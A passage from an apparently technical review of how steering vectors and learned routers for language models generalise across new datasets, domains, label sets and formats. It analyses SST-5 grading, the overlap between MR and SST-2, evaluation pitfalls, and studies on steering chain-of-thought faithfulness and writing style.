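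Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026), in *SeLMRoute*, test a router separately on new datasets and new domains. The router describes each query by the answers to sixteen questions about it, such as whether it requires mathematical reasoning, and predicts which of 20 language models will do best. They test it on new queries from known datasets, then leave out one of the 15 datasets at a time, and finally all the datasets in one of five domains, such as code or mathematics. The scores are the average accuracy, in percent, of the models the router picks.

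| Description of the query | Known datasets | New dataset | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen questions | 72.08 | 67.02 | 65.66 |
| Text embedding | 71.16 | 67.29 | 67.31 |
| Domain label only | 71.08 | 65.94 | 65.64 |

With the sixteen questions, five of the 6.4 points are lost as soon as the dataset is new. With text embeddings, removing the whole domain causes no further loss. Anyone who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the new domain. The other 1.4 points may not all come from distance, because leaving out a domain also leaves less training data. On new datasets, every version does worse than sending all queries to the single best model, which scores 69.23%, although that model was picked partly with hindsight.

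The same two rules would work for the twelve text datasets. Fitting on SST-2 and testing on MR holds out a dataset. To hold out sentiment, one would fit on AGNews, TREC, CSQA and PIQA and test on all three sentiment sets.

### A small suite with separate changes

Testing on held-out existing datasets still changes several things at once. To separate the changes, one has to build the tests around a single starting point. Suppose the fitting task is to label film reviews as negative or positive.

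| Change | Texts | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Film reviews | What is the verdict? | Negative, positive |
| Labels | Film reviews | What is the verdict? | Five grades |
| Domain | Appliance reviews | What is the verdict? | Negative, positive |
| Format | Film reviews | What is the verdict? | A, B |
| Reasoning | Film reviews | What did the reviewer expect beforehand? | Negative, positive |

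The reasoning test is the hardest to build. "I went in hoping for a classic and nearly fell asleep" combines a positive expectation with a negative verdict, and the model has to infer the expectation from indirect evidence. Many reviews don't reveal any expectation, so annotators would have to select those that do. The verdict question should then use the same reviews, so that only the question changes. Expectation and verdict should agree in exactly half the items, so that a model that ignores the new question and reports the verdict scores only 50%.

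In the format test, the letter that stands for "positive" should vary from item to item. The appliance reviews should match the film reviews in length and share of positive verdicts. The rows should use the same reviews wherever possible, so that one can compare results item by item.

There are six pairs of changes: five grades of appliance reviews, five grades with letters, five grades of expectation, appliance reviews with letters, expectations of an appliance, and expectations of a film with letters. Together with the starting point and the single changes, this makes eleven test sets. Combinations of three and four would bring the total to sixteen, but the pairs already show whether the effects of two changes simply add up. If $g_0$ is the gain at the starting point, $g_a$ and $g_b$ the gains after one change each, and $g_{ab}$ the gain after both, the interaction is

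$$I_{ab} = g_{ab} - g_a - g_b + g_0$$

Suppose a vector gains 12 points at the starting point, 9 with letters and 7 on expectations. If the losses of 3 and 5 points add up, the gain with both changes is 4 and the interaction is zero. If accuracy with both changes instead falls 3 points below zero-shot, the interaction is −7, and we could not have predicted this harm from either change alone. Positive interactions are harder to interpret. Gains of 12, 0, 0 and 0 give an interaction of +12 only because the first change had already removed the whole gain. Interactions are also noisy. With four independent gains of equal precision, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a single gain.

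A single near/far split can't distinguish vectors that fail for different reasons. Suppose two vectors each gain 12 points at the starting point, but nothing when the judgement changes to expectations and the labels change to letters. The first still gains 12 points if only one of these changes is made. The second still gains 12 points if only the labels change, but nothing if only the judgement changes. In a far group where the labels and judgement always change together, neither vector gains anything. Using the old label words with the new judgement would restore the first vector's gain but not the second's. CB poses this problem in the twelve-dataset suite.

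We don't yet know how common such interactions are for steering vectors. For machine-learning models more broadly, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of source and target data in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They found that combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, and that a model that performs better under one shift tends to perform better under others. If that holds for steering, a coarse split may be enough to rank methods, and testing each change separately would mainly help explain why a method fails.

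### Keeping the test held out

The layer, strength, token position and prompt wording should come from the fitting tasks and then stay fixed. Scores on the data used to choose these settings overstate performance, so they shouldn't be reported as results. For example, *Beyond Static RAG* (2026) tests a router that uses fixed thresholds to decide how to process long documents. The router agreed with the best choice 99% of the time on the data used to set the thresholds, but 88.5% of the time on 50 documents from another dataset. The paper treats the first figure only as an upper bound.

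Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, come close to following the rule for steering. They derive vectors for concepts such as counting and spatial relations from text-only models and add them to models that also take images. They choose the layer and strength for each concept by searching on part of CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, then keep both settings for five new datasets. Vectors from mean differences raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average over three models, or about 4.5 points without CLEVR, a counting dataset with unusually large gains.

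The one exception was that Gan and colleagues used 25 or 50 labelled items from each new dataset to choose whether to steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both. They left these items out of the final scores, but the labels still influenced a setting, which strictly makes all five datasets fitting tasks. With three options and so few items, the choice probably added little to the scores. The shift is also near, because the new datasets contain the same kinds of spatial and counting questions about different images.

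Tuning on the fitting tasks may select a strength that is too high for other tasks. One remedy is to leave out one fitting task at a time, fit on the others, and choose the settings that do best on the tasks left out. This tunes for transfer without using the test suite. Perifanis and colleagues use a similar nested procedure to cut their sixteen questions to twelve, choosing the twelve within each training portion. Accuracy was 72.49% with twelve questions and 72.64% with all sixteen.

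Researchers also need to decide the grouping in advance and record the reason for each placement. AI2SciE, for example, could reasonably go in either group. A researcher who waits for the score may be tempted to call it far if the score is good, which makes the method look more general, or to drop it as a poor test if the score is bad.

Finally, one should check for duplicates. Perifanis and colleagues normalised the text of their 11,481 queries and found 58 surplus copies, which they kept on the same side of each split as the originals. That is only 0.5% of the data, but the check takes almost no effort. However, their rule matches queries only within a dataset, so it would miss a query that appears in two datasets, which is the kind of copy that matters when a whole dataset is held out. For a steering suite, the search has to run across datasets, particularly those with a common source,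 such as SST-2 and MR. It should also cover near-copies, because a review with one clause missing can still reveal the answer.

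## Finer labels for the same judgement

SST-2 and SST-5 both grade how favourable a remark about a film is, but SST-2 has two grades and SST-5 has five. A vector fitted on SST-2 might make the model better at using its estimate of how favourable a sentence is, which would also help with five grades. Or it might only change how likely the model is to answer "negative" rather than "positive", which would help little when the right answer is "terrible".

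### From five grades to two

The five grades came first, in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues split excerpts from film reviews into 11,855 sentences and had three people rate every sentence and every phrase inside it. The raters used a slider with 25 positions and seven labelled marks, from "very negative" to "very positive". They rarely chose the extremes, so Socher and colleagues merged the two strongest marks on each side, leaving five grades.

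To get SST-2 from these, one merges the grades again. According to *Distilling BERT for low complexity network training* (2021), grades 0 and 1 count as negative and grades 3 and 4 as positive. Course slides from Stanford give the number of sentences per grade:

| Grade | Label in the suite's prompt | Training | Validation | In SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | terrible | 1,092 | 139 | Negative |
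| 1 | negative | 2,218 | 289 | Negative |
| 2 | neutral | 1,624 | 229 | Left out |
| 3 | positive | 2,322 | 279 | Positive |
| 4 | great | 1,288 | 165 | Positive |

SST-5 therefore changes more than the labels. About a fifth of its sentences are neutral, and SST-2 contains no neutral sentences. *DynaSent* (2020) reports that when the validation sentences were relabelled, the neutral grade matched the new labels worst by far. Many neutral sentences had mixed sentiment or no majority label, so grade 2 isn't a clean midpoint. The prompt also changes slightly, from "Review:" to "Sentence:". The standard SST-2 training set has about 67,000 items, far more than the number of sentences in the treebank, so it must include phrases. A vector fitted on it may have come largely from fragments.

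The label words are also a problem. Grade 0, labelled "terrible", combines the raters' marks "negative" and "very negative". Raters seldom used "very negative", so most sentences labelled "terrible" are ones they called "negative". The label "negative" is used instead for sentences they called "somewhat negative". A model that uses these words as the raters did will therefore get many sentences wrong until it learns the convention.

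### A fixed vector and five logits

Suppose the vector is added just before the output. The logit of label $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the model stores for that word. With steering it becomes

$$z_k' = w_k\cdot(h+\beta v) = z_k + \beta\, w_k\cdot v$$

The added term doesn't contain $h$. Each label's logit moves by its own fixed amount, which is the same for every sentence.

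Here are invented logits for three unfavourable sentences:

| Sentence | Right answer | terrible | negative | neutral | positive | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A little slow in the middle." | negative | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2. "Unwatchable from start to finish." | terrible | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3. "I want those two hours back." | terrible | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

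Without steering, the model answers "negative" for all three sentences, which is right only for sentence 1. A vector that adds 1.5 to the "terrible" logit and nothing to the others corrects sentence 2, where "terrible" rises to 4.5, and doesn't change the answer to sentence 1. The model still gets sentence 3 wrong, because "terrible" only reaches 3.0. No fixed shift of the logits gets all three right, because correcting sentence 3 takes an increase of more than 2.5, and anything above 2.0 makes the model call sentence 1 "terrible" too.

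The choice between "terrible" and "negative" depends on the gap between their logits, which is −2.0, −1.0 and −2.5 for the three sentences. Steering adds a fixed shift to this gap, which moves the cut-off above which the model answers "terrible" but can't reorder the sentences. It can therefore correct a general bias against "terrible", which may help a lot given the label words, but it can't separate harsher sentences from milder ones unless the logits already rank them that way.

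The SST-2 fitting data only constrain how "negative" moves relative to "positive", so a vector fitted on them isn't fitted to this cut-off. Its effect on "terrible", "neutral" and "great" is a by-product of how similar the model's weights for those words are to its weights for "negative" and "positive".

The derivation leaves out two things. First, Llama and Qwen models rescale the activation before computing the logits. This divides all the steered logits by the same number, so it can't change which is highest. But a fixed vector shifts the logits more for sentences with small activations, so the shift isn't quite the same for every sentence.

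The second omission matters more. Researchers usually add the vector in earlier layers, and the layers after that are nonlinear. For a small push, the shift in logit $k$ is roughly

$$\Delta z_k \approx \beta\, w_k^\top J(h)\, v$$

where $h$ is now the activation at the steered layer and $J(h)$ describes how the final activation responds to small changes there. Because $J$ depends on the sentence, a fixed vector can have an effect that varies with the sentence, and the effect could happen to be larger for harsh reviews.

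An input-dependent method can produce such variation directly. If the adjustment is $Mh + c$ instead of $v$, with a fitted matrix $M$ and a fixed vector $c$, the shift near the output is $\beta\, w_k\cdot c + \beta\, w_k \cdot Mh$. The second term can raise "terrible" for sentence 3 and not for sentence 1 if $h$ carries some information about how harsh the sentence is. But the method still has to learn $M$ from training data, and SST-2 gives harsh and mild sentences the same label.

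### Scores after fitting on other tasks

Li and colleagues report these accuracies on SST-5, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | LIVE | M²IV | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.8 | 37.4 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.4 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 30.8 | 31.6 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | 42.2 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 35.0 | 36.6 |

The few-shot prompts contain examples from the five fitting tasks, so they never show "terrible" or "great" as a label. They still improve all three models by 6 to 15 points. ICR gains 9 to 13 points. The vector methods gain between 1.8 and 7.4, except on Qwen, where LIVE loses 0.6 points (three sentences out of 500) and M²IV gains 0.2.

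Qwen is the most informative case. On SST-2 it scored 54.0% zero-shot, close to guessing, and 95.6% with demonstrations. The second score shows that it can tell praise from criticism, so in the zero-shot test it was probably overusing one of the two labels. The three vector methods raised its SST-2 score by 32 to 35 points but its SST-5 score by at most 3.2, as we would expect if they mainly corrected a preference between two words. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the data behind the baseline vectors is unknown and Llama 3.1 shows a different pattern. The same methods barely changed Llama's SST-2 score, which was already 87.8%, but added 3 to 7 points on SST-5.

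The scores are too low to show that ICR transfers a graded quantity, despite its larger gain. A model that always distinguished negative sentences from positive ones, but only ever answered "negative" or "positive", would get all the mild sentences right and everything else wrong. It would score 52% on the validation set (568 of 1,101 sentences), which is higher than every score in the table.

The comparison also holds with ICR's real accuracy. Llama 2 with ICR scores 86.4% on SST-2. If the SST-2 prompt were run on the SST-5 sentences and the answers left unchanged, it would score about 41%, even if all the SST-2 errors fell on mild sentences. ICR gets 38.6% when all five labels are offered. For Qwen the figures are 44% and 41.4%, and for Llama 3.1 they are 43% and 36.6%. So on all three models, ICR would probably have scored higher without the three new labels.

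Li and colleagues also tested versions of ICR that keep the overall size of the router's weights or gates but spread it evenly over the directions or heads. On Llama 2, SST-5 accuracy fell to about 30%. This suggests that the detailed, input-dependent settings matter, though not specifically for grading, because AGNews accuracy also fell by around 20 points. They also tested LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trained matrices to its weights. They applied it only at the output layer and trained it on the five fitting tasks. It scored 40.8% on Qwen and 37.4% on Llama 3.1, about the same as ICR, so the gain doesn't seem to require changing attention.

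### Scores after fitting on SST-5 itself

Woo and colleagues fitted and tested each method on SST-5, with the same label words. The table compares I2CL with their own method, Attention-Patching, and with Iterative Vectors, which refines the activation differences made by demonstrations and adds the result as fixed vectors.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | Iterative Vectors | Attention-Patching |
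|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 28.6 | 43.8 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36.8 | 48.0 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.8 | 47.8 | 41.9 | 45.9 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.2 | 51.1 | 44.6 | 40.3 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.6 | 55.3 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 53.8 |

None of these models appears in the ICR paper, and most started from a higher zero-shot score, so the two tables are only roughly comparable. I2CL, the only steering method in both, gained 4.8 points on average when fitted on SST-5, and 2.7 in the earlier table. If that difference is real, the change of task still accounts for only part of I2CL's weak result.

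The two parts of Attention-Patching correspond to the $Mh + c$ above. On SST-5 with Llama 3.2, the matrix alone scored 46.6%, while the fixed vector alone, a plain average, scored 34.2%. But Iterative Vectors reached 45.9% on the same model with fixed vectors only, so this gap doesn't show that grading needs an input-dependent method. Iterative Vectors may have found better cut-offs between the labels or benefited from the later layers, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

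Even here, most scores are below 52%. The few higher scores don't show that a model can tell "terrible" from "negative" either, because a model that correctly sorted sentences into negative, neutral and positive would reach 72% without using "terrible" or "great".

### Measures that accuracy hides

Both papers score SST-5 by five-way accuracy. Potts, who co-authored the treebank, calls this form of the task "particularly punishing" because accuracy penalizes mistaking grade 0 for grade 1 as much as mistaking it for grade 4.

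Take a model that always picks the right side but only uses the strongest words. It calls every unfavourable sentence "terrible" and every favourable one "great", and splits the neutral ones between the two. On the validation set, its confusion matrix, which counts the answers given for each true grade, looks like this:

| True grade | terrible | negative | neutral | positive | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
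| terrible | 139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 289 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neutral | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 114 |
| positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 279 |
| great | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 165 |

Only 304 answers are correct, or 27.6%, about what Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 score zero-shot. Yet the model never confuses praise with criticism.

Two summary numbers make this visible. The mean distance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

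where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted grade and $y_i$ the true one, both from 0 to 4. Merged accuracy leaves out the sentences whose true grade is neutral, merges the other grades back to two, and counts an answer of "neutral" as wrong. The next table compares the model with three others that are just as simple.

| Behaviour | Five-way accuracy | Mean distance | Merged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side, strong words only | 27.6% | 0.93 | 100% |
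| Always "negative" | 26.2% | 1.29 | 49.1% |
| Always "neutral" | 20.8% | 1.07 | 0% |
| Right side, mild words only | 51.6% | 0.48 | 100% |

The first two models are almost tied on five-way accuracy, but one judges sentiment perfectly and the other gives answers that don't depend on the sentence. The first and last models differ by 24 points although they make the same judgement about every sentence. A fixed shift from the strong words to the mild ones would turn one into the other, and a paper that reported only accuracy would show a very large gain. Mean distance also has weaknesses. It gives a fairly good score to a model that always answers "neutral", and it assumes that the grades are evenly spaced, which is doubtful for the neutral grade, so it's worth computing with and without the neutral sentences.

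None of these numbers separately measures how well the model tells "terrible" from "negative", but the logits from the scoring procedure can be used to measure this. The score is the share of all pairs of one "terrible" and one "negative" sentence in which the "terrible" sentence has the higher value for the "terrible" logit minus the "negative" logit. Chance is 50%. In the three-sentence example, this difference is larger for sentence 2 than for sentence 1 and smaller for sentence 3 than for sentence 1, so the score is 50%, and no fixed shift of the logits can change it. If the score rises after steering, the method has improved the grading, whereas a rise in accuracy alone means that the cut-offs have moved.

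## The same task in a new text domain

A domain test keeps the question, labels and prompt format but changes the texts. The new texts may differ in topic (ovens instead of films), genre (tweets instead of reviews) or source (customers instead of critics). Translating the texts into another language would be a more drastic change of the same sort. A vector fitted on film reviews should help with all of these if it carries the distinction between praise and criticism, but it may not if it mostly carries the vocabulary of film critics, since a word like "unpredictable" is a compliment to a thriller but a complaint about an oven.

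### A shared part and a domain part

Call the fitting domain $A$ and write the vector as

$$v_A = s + d_A$$

where $s$ is the part that a vector fitted on any domain would contain, and $d_A$ is the part that only this domain contributes. For a small push, the vector changes the gap between the logits of "positive" and "negative" by roughly

$$\Delta(h) \approx \beta\, g(h)\cdot s + \beta\, g(h)\cdot d_A$$

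where $h$ is the activation at the steered layer and $g(h)$ describes how the gap responds to small changes there. On film reviews, $d_A$ may do useful work. On oven reviews, the later layers may not respond to it, and then the vector is just weaker than it was at home. Or they may respond in the wrong direction, and then $d_A$ cancels some of the benefit of $s$. A vector fitted on the new domain $B$ would contain $d_B$ instead, so the film vector's effect differs from that of a freshly fitted one by $\beta\, g(h)\cdot(d_A - d_B)$.

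A steering vector added just before the output only shifts the cut-off between the two labels, so it transfers whenever the new texts need a similar shift.

The method used to compute $d_A$ affects what it contains. The mean difference in activations between favourable and unfavourable film reviews cancels the subject, because both sets are about films, but keeps the particular ways in which critics praise and pan them. Subtracting zero-shot activations from few-shot ones may keep the subject as well, because even if the query is about a film, only the few-shot prompt has ten extra film reviews before it.

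One can estimate the two parts by fitting a second vector, $v_B$, on another domain with the same labels. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ have the same length $|d|$ and are perpendicular to each other and to $s$, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2+|d|^2}$$

so a cosine of 0.8 would mean that the shared part accounts for 80% of the squared length. Half the difference, $(v_A - v_B)/2$, contains no $s$ at all. Steering with it on a third domain shows whether the domain parts do anything by themselves, which the cosine can't show, because a short component may have a large effect if $g$ happens to point along it.

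In the decomposition behind In-Context Routing (ICR), which looks similar, Li and colleagues use "domain" to mean a whole dataset. Their SST-2 part therefore includes both the sentiment judgement and the film vocabulary, which a test of text domain must separate.

### Accuracy on MR

These are the accuracies on MR, the suite's domain test, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | LIVE | M²IV | ICR |
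|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2 | 98.6 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2 | 91.8 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 83.6 |

ICR's 25-point gain on Qwen is its largest on any of the seven shifted datasets. The contrast with the vector methods is clearest when the gains on MR stand next to those on SST-2, the fitting task with the same labels and template:

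| Method | Llama 2: SST-2 | Llama 2: MR | Qwen2.5: SST-2 | Qwen2.5: MR | Llama 3.1: SST-2 | Llama 3.1: MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2CL | +7.4 | −0.6 | +32.4 | +4.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| LIVE | +7.6 | +1.6 | +33.8 | +4.2 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| M²IV | +7.8 | +1.8 | +35.0 | +6.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| ICR | +7.8 | +7.6 | +37.0 | +25.0 | +0.8 | +1.4 |

On Llama 2 and Qwen, all four methods do about equally well on SST-2, but only ICR keeps most of its gain on MR. M²IV keeps about a fifth of its gain. Taken at face value, these results imply that the vectors consist largely of $d_A$ and that routing attention captures $s$.

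But LoRA came within a point of ICR on both Qwen (88.5%) and Llama 3.1 (83.0%), as it did on SST-5, so the gain doesn't require attention routing. The gain also doesn't seem to require a broad mixture of tasks, since ICR fitted without CSQA and PIQA scored 80.2% on MR with Llama 2, slightly more than when fitted on all five tasks. Nobody has reported results with SST-2 left out, which would be a more telling test.

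### MR and SST-2 contain the same sentences

MR's texts come from the same domain as SST-2's, contrary to what the face-value reading assumes. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published MR in 2005 as a set of 10,662 review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes, half of them positive and half negative. SST-2 comes from the Stanford treebank, which starts from the same snippets. In the supplementary material to their 2013 paper, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues describe going back to the website for "the same 10,662 sentences". They dropped 57 snippets in foreign languages, which left 10,605, or 99.5% of MR. They report in the main paper that their parser split about 1,100 of the remaining snippets into several sentences, which brought the total to 11,855 sentences.

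MR takes its labels from the critic's verdict on the film, "fresh" or "rotten", while the treebank's labels come from people who read only the excerpt, so the two can disagree. A snippet containing "feels empty and unsatisfying" is positive in MR because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. "Light, cute and forgettable" is also positive in MR, although readers placed it only slightly above neutral. MR also includes the neutral sentences that SST-2 leaves out, and labels them by the critic's verdict.

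MR is close to the reverse of a domain test because it keeps $p(x)$ nearly fixed, apart from the neutral sentences, and changes $p(y\mid x)$. The change is small in practice, since Woo and colleagues report that the unsteered Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3.5 0.8B score only 1.4 to 2.0 points lower on MR than on SST-2.

#### Can MR test items occur in the fitting data?

They can, and probably did. Li and colleagues drew their SST-2 examples from its training split. The treebank's training split has 6,920 sentences that are not neutral, 58% of all its sentences. If the 500 MR test items are a random sample of the whole of MR, then roughly 290 of them are also labelled training sentences in SST-2. (For the snippets that the parser split, the match is only partial.)

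The number of those among the router's 5,000 SST-2 items depends on the release. The common release has about 67,000 items and includes fragments such as "funny yet" and "rich and sudden wisdom", both of which appear in a copy on Hugging Face. With that release, about 22 of the 500 MR test items would be among the router's training items, along with fragments of others. With a release of whole sentences only, such as the 9,613-item version described in IEEE DataPort's *movie reviews;Stanford Sentiment Treebank*, the number would be about 210.

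Li and colleagues state that the test sets are disjoint from the training sources, which is true of the dataset names, but the origin of the sentences implies that they overlap unless someone filtered them. They cite Pang and Lee for MR without naming a release or a split, and don't mention removing shared sentences. Their MR items could all come from the treebank's validation and test portions, but that would be extremely unlikely under random sampling. Anyone searching for the copies should normalise the text first, since Socher and colleagues restored capitals and repaired quotation marks, and should match sentences inside snippets as well as whole snippets.

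I doubt that memorised labels explain much of ICR's score. The router trained for only two passes over the data, and it can only set weights and gates from an embedding of the text. ICR also reached 91.0% on SST-2's own test sentences with Qwen, so it can correctly label film reviews it hasn't seen. The overlap matters because it makes MR a second in-domain test. ICR's scores are consistent with that. Its gain on Llama 2 is almost the same on both datasets, and its accuracy on Qwen falls by 1.6 points from SST-2 to MR, about the drop that MR's noisier labels would cause.

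#### Results that the overlap makes harder to explain

If the sentences and the prompt are the same, one fixed vector should have nearly the same effect on both datasets. Yet with M²IV, Qwen scores 89.0% on SST-2 and only 71.2% on MR. A domain-specific part of the vector can't explain this gap, because the domain doesn't change. Perhaps the baselines, whose fitting data is unknown, used a different vector for each dataset.

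That can't be the whole explanation, because the zero-shot scores are also odd. Unsteered Qwen scores 10.4 points higher on MR than on SST-2, while the two Llama models score about 6 points lower. With 500 items in each sample, chance would rarely produce gaps this large. Some difference in how the texts were prepared, such as capitalization or spacing, may have changed how often Qwen picks each label.

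The few-shot scores are also hard to believe. Llama 2 scored 98.6%, or seven errors in 500, even though the labels don't always match the text. None of the methods that Woo and colleagues tried on the much larger Gemma 2 27B exceeded 93.8%. Qwen scored only 70.2% with the same kind of mixed demonstrations as Llama 2.

MR is also a weak test today because newer models have little room to improve on it. Woo and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 93.8% and 86.4% on MR zero-shot, and no method they tried improved either score, even though they fitted each method on MR itself. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best result was 2.2 points above zero-shot. Reviews of restaurants or appliances would better test a real change of domain, preferably reviews that the unsteered model often gets wrong.

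### When the test set matters more than the fitting set

A different behaviour gives better evidence about subject matter. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steer models to mention more often what influenced their answers. They add one of four cues to a multiple-choice question, each pointing to a wrong option, and check whether the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, mentions the cue. The cues are a remark that a Stanford professor favours the option, a block of XML metadata, a hint about how to trick the grader, and an improper insider tip.

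The main vectors are mean differences between the activations on reasoning that mentions the cue and on reasoning that doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues add each vector at every generated token and count two kinds of change. A conversion is a response that mentions the cue only with steering, and a regression is one that mentions it only without. The effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{ack}} = \frac{n_{\text{conv}} - n_{\text{regr}}}{n}$$

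where $n$ is the number of test questions, between 129 and 165 for each combination of model, dataset and cue.

They arranged the results in transfer matrices, with fitting settings as rows and test settings as columns. One kind of matrix keeps the Stanford cue and varies the dataset across BBH (a mix of reasoning problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). This tests transfer to a new domain, because the behaviour and the answer format stay the same while the questions change. The other kind keeps GPQA and varies the cue. They made one of each kind for Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B.

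Steering worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, where vectors fitted and tested on the same dataset raised the share of responses that mention the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. When Nguyen and colleagues moved vectors between settings, the columns of the matrices were much more uniform than the rows. The table shows how the effect of a transferred vector correlates with the effect that each of its two settings has with its own vector:

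| What varies | Correlation with the test setting's own effect | Correlation with the fitting setting's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Cue | 0.87 | 0.11 |

So the performance of MMLU's own vector on MMLU helps predict how well a vector from another dataset will do there, but that vector's performance on its original dataset hardly helps.

The first correlation is too high because the transferred vector and the test setting's own vector are compared with the same unsteered responses, so an unusual baseline shifts both effects together. To correct for this, Nguyen and colleagues measured one effect on half of the questions and the other effect on the other half. The correlations fell to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for cues, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to noise in the half-sized samples. The correction is imprecise for cues. The second correlation is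 low partly because the matched pairs are left out, so the most steerable setting in a matrix, when used for fitting, can only be paired with less steerable test settings.

Other results support this. Four ways of building the vector, including one that targets a sentence naming no particular cue, gave effects between 24 and 28 points on MMLU. The vectors may transfer partly because their directions are similar. Three of the four cue vectors on Gemma-3 12B had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. But this similarity isn't necessary, since the BBH vector transferred without being aligned with the other two dataset vectors.

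#### How a vector can fail at home and work elsewhere

Qwen-3.5's vectors had almost no effect on BBH and MMLU, where they were fitted, but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA. A vector can have little effect on the datasets used to fit it because a mean difference is calculated from examples with and without the behaviour, without testing whether adding the result changes any answers.

Suppose that a model mentions the cue whenever some internal score is above zero, and that the vector raises the score by 1. In one set of 100 questions, 60 already score above zero, 39 score below −1, and one scores in between. This set has plenty of contrast for computing a good vector, but steering gains only one point on it. If 25 of the 100 questions in another set score between −1 and 0, the same vector gains 25 points there. The gain depends on how many questions are borderline, which is determined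 by the test questions and the steering strength, so it gives little information about the direction.

A dataset can have more room for improvement without having more borderline cases. On MMLU, steering raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses that mentioned the Stanford cue from 62% to 89%. On GPQA, the share across all four cues rose only from 47% to 54%.

A small net effect can also hide many changes in individual responses. On GPQA with the Stanford cue, steering Gemma-3 12B converted 22% of the responses and reversed 16%, so it altered more than a third of them for a net gain of six points. Such a vector could produce a much larger net gain on questions where fewer responses regress.

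Still, the Qwen example is only suggestive, and it is much weaker evidence than the large MMLU effect on Gemma-3 12B. Its own GPQA vector for the Stanford cue converted 15% of 136 responses and reversed 10%, a net gain of 5 points with a standard error of about 4. The transferred vectors share the same baseline responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the steered layer separately for each setting, based on how well a simple classifier could detect mentions of the cue at that layer, and they warn that this confounds the effects of layer and dataset.

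As with the robot arm, a weak result therefore needs to be compared with the result from a vector fitted on the target domain. The weak result is evidence that the transferred vector contains too much $d_A$ only if the target-domain vector does clearly better.

### From style examples to summaries and emails

In free text, a change of domain often brings a new writing task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) fitted vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for 36 writing preferences, including a formal tone, rhetorical questions, emojis and rhyme. Each model answered short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with instructions to show a trait or to avoid it. This gave 5,000 responses per trait before filtering. The vector for a trait is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of responses.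 Because the questions cover many subjects and both sets answer the same ones, the effect of the subject should largely cancel out.

The test tasks came from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025). Each task is to write a short summary or email based on a supplied article or notes. Subbiah and colleagues used 125 summary tasks, with material ranging from news to film reviews, and 100 email tasks. They chose each vector's layer and strength using the fitting questions, not the test tasks.

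Many traits were stronger or weaker on the new tasks, and more of the large losses were in summaries than in emails. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly on both models. Tweet style was among the ten weakest traits on the fitting questions for both models, but it was much stronger on PLUME. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that added style is less natural in summaries because they are impersonal. The word "short" in the prompts may also matter, because a short summary has little space for headers and is more like a tweet.

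The comparison doesn't account for that last possibility. Subbiah and colleagues subtract the steered PLUME score from the steered score on the fitting questions. If an unsteered summary already reads like a tweet, the trait can appear to transfer well even if the vector has no effect. The scores also come from different judges. GPT-4.1-mini rated the fitting answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o rated the PLUME texts on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, so a trait's scores can differ because one judge is stricter about it.

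The fitting scores are probably too high as well, because Subbiah and colleagues tried up to about twenty combinations of layer and strength for each trait, scored each on only five questions, and kept the one with the highest trait expression among those that stayed coherent. This selection may explain part of the apparent loss on PLUME.

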